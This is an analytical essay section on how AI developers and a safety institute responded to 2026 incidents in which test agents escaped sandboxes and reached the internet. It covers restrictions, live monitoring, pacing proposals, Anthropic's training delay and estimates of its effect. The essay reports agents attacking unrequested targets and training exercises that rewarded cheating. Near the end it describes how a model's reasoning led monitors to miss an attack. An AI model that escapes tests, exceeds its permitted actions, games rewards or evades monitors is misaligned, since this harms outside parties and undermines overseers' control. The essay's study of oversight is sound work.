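### What they took away

All three organisations imposed restrictions, most of them narrow:

| Power | Who restricted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
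| Research use of the unreleased prototype | OpenAI | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model |
| Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Anthropic | Tests had resumed by 31 August, with live monitoring |
| Higher-risk training exercises | Anthropic | Most resumed after several weeks, but some were still paused on 31 August |
| Internet access by default in cybersecurity tests | AISI | Staff must now justify granting it |

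OpenAI also tightened controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

These responses count against a strong version of the fourth link, because organisations gave up useful work within hours or days of learning about a failure. They later restored much of the autonomy, but with more scrutiny than before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new software that monitors each test as it runs. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic later checked the software against the behaviour in the incidents, it caught that behaviour reliably.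 Waymo's first repair, however, failed to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes.

Anthropic restarted its tests before it had finished investigating why the models behaved as they did. That is defensible if the new monitors work, since they should stop a reckless model as well as a confused one. It does mean the company restored the permission because it trusted the monitoring.

Anthropic's August account also covered a step it took before the incidents. In April, it froze changes to its main training exercises for about a month after finding that some rewarded cheating and others were broken. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises and returned them to use only after staff had fixed them. A company can evidently interrupt its own work without a public failure. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises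 stayed in use for longer.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". An ad hoc pause depends on whether the people in charge are alarmed at the time, and they may be less alarmed by the third incident than by the first.

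### Calls for a slower pace

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,100 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

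The letter therefore asked for the means to slow down later and required no immediate change from its signatories. Critics accused the signatories of trying to shape regulation in their own favour, of being naive about China, and of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. OpenAI's official position also left the timing open. In a statement that Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company expected the world to need slower progress "at some point in the future".

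Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that in the Hugging Face incident a group of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.

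Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

These statements are good evidence that confidence had fallen among people who know the technology well, but much weaker evidence that anyone was withdrawing autonomy, because Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

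### Six weeks and 14 days

Amodei announced more concrete measures on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually longest stage of building it, from November until at least January so that it had time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

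Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Finally, it will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage. The delay is therefore not a simple case of people withdrawing trust after an AI failed, although the Hugging Face incident had helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. If we take him at his word, the delay shows a developer holding back before its own system forced it to, which the storyline leaves out.

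The measures also apply mostly to models that Anthropic has not yet built or released. It kept selling its existing models and let its staff keep using them. Delaying autonomy for a new model is easier than withdrawing it from an existing one, because nobody depends on the new model yet.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone the date when AI reaches dangerous levels of ability. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. When pretraining starts in January, the company can use everything it has learned since November, so it recovers most of the lost time.

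The waiting period has a larger effect in these models if companies keep using it:

| Measure | Estimated by | Median or modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
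| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |

The last two figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the AI Futures Project's own model and so is not independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep working during a wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delay adds up because the wait applies to every new model. If reaching superintelligence took six more generations of models, and each wait stopped all research, the total would still be only 84 days.

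Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 km/h. Lifland calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction and likes the idea of companies practising a waiting period, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China.

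Amodei, however, calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *AI 2027*, the fictional committee keeps using Agent-4 because a rival is two months behind. A real company accepting a six-week delay in a close race is some evidence against that part of the story, though it would be stronger evidence if the company had lost more than a few days of progress.

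The estimate of two to three days doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be. If the extra work prevents a theft or removes a dangerous habit from the model, the delay could be very valuable even if it barely postpones dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic's extra work has achieved little by January, a six-month delay might not have helped either.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a fake pause would lead someone inside the company to expose it. The outside evaluators who have started work at Anthropic might settle this kind of question.

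Investors apparently did not mind the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. The rise doesn't show whether investors admired the caution or just expected it to cost very little.

### What customers would have to change

Customers had less reason to react than the developers, because the incidents happened in tests with important safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and that auto mode in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told organisations using AI agents that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry-wide pattern, but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

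A customer can increase scrutiny after its own failure, as Amazon did when it tightened its review requirements after its coding agent knocked out a cloud service in December 2025. A developer can also make changes that reduce users' scrutiny of its product. Eight days after disclosing its incidents, Anthropic announced auto mode as the new default in Claude Code, so many users would see fewer requests for approval just as the company was adding checks to its tests. Those two decisions are consistent if software checks commands better than tired people do, but they show how human scrutiny can fall during a period of public alarm.

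To judge whether customers lost trust, it would help to know how many agents could change live systems without a person's approval before and after July, and how long any new restrictions lasted. The summer's three disclosures don't include these figures. Sales figures would be a poor guide, since a company can buy more AI while giving each agent less access.

### Accidents as the price of the technology

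Some observers think we should expect, and perhaps want, a limited response. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, Perrow argued that very complex systems will sometimes fail in ways that even perfect management could not prevent. He suggested that society might need to redesign or abandon such systems. The essay replies that society can also decide that an occasional accident is preferable to starting again, or gradually come to accept such accidents without ever making a decision.

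Its main example is the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in the program made it spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Five weeks later, officials announced an emergency response team, which started with four part-time staff. Experts then spent more than a decade building a wider system for handling attacks, and computer scientists did not give up on networks. On this view, the Hugging Face incident was a warning that did little harm, and the sensible response is to get better at dealing with accidents.

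The term fits Anthropic's incidents quite well, because they arose from a misunderstanding between two organisations that each thought the test was sealed. It fits AISI's less well, because AISI knew that its agents had internet access and had accepted the risk, which is closer to what Vaughan found at NASA. IST also identifies three conditions present in every case: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents live, and the agents had a route to the internet. Testers could have changed at least one of these beforehand, so these particular accidents were probably avoidable, even if others would have happened eventually.

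Learning from accidents also requires the early ones to be small. The student's worm was a nuisance that people could clean up within days. If Amodei is right about what a more capable group of agents could do, there may not be many more warnings that do so little damage. The essay concedes that we don't have nearly two decades to prepare this time.

### Why a company might keep an AI it trusts less

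The normal-accident argument helps explain how people can lose trust in a technology and go on using it. Suppose giving up an AI for a month would cost a company 10, and a serious failure would cost it 100. If the company puts the chance of failure that month at 1 per cent, the expected loss from keeping the AI is 1. If a scandal then raises its estimate to 5 per cent, the expected loss rises to 5, which is still less than 10, so the company keeps the AI despite trusting it less. A year earlier, when fewer people depended on the AI, giving it up might have cost only 2, and the company would have dropped it after the same scandal.

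The company may also be ignoring part of the damage. If a failure would do another 200 in damage to outsiders, the total expected loss is 15, and stopping for the month would be better overall. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

AI developers themselves now have a lot to lose by going back to research without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, discuss an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If that is right, a company that stopped using AI in its research for six months would lose about two and a half months of progress at its current rate. If AI made research only 10 per cent faster, the company would lose about two weeks. METR's estimate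 is very uncertain, and the calculation assumes that researchers could return to their old methods without having lost any skill.

If a rival stopped at the same time, much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping would disappear, which is why the signatories of the July letter wanted governments involved. But the companies would still depend on AI for safety work. To look for further incidents, for example, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. At five minutes per record, that reading would have taken people more than 400 years of full-time work. Anthropic also found that one set of its AI monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the systems under attack as not real.
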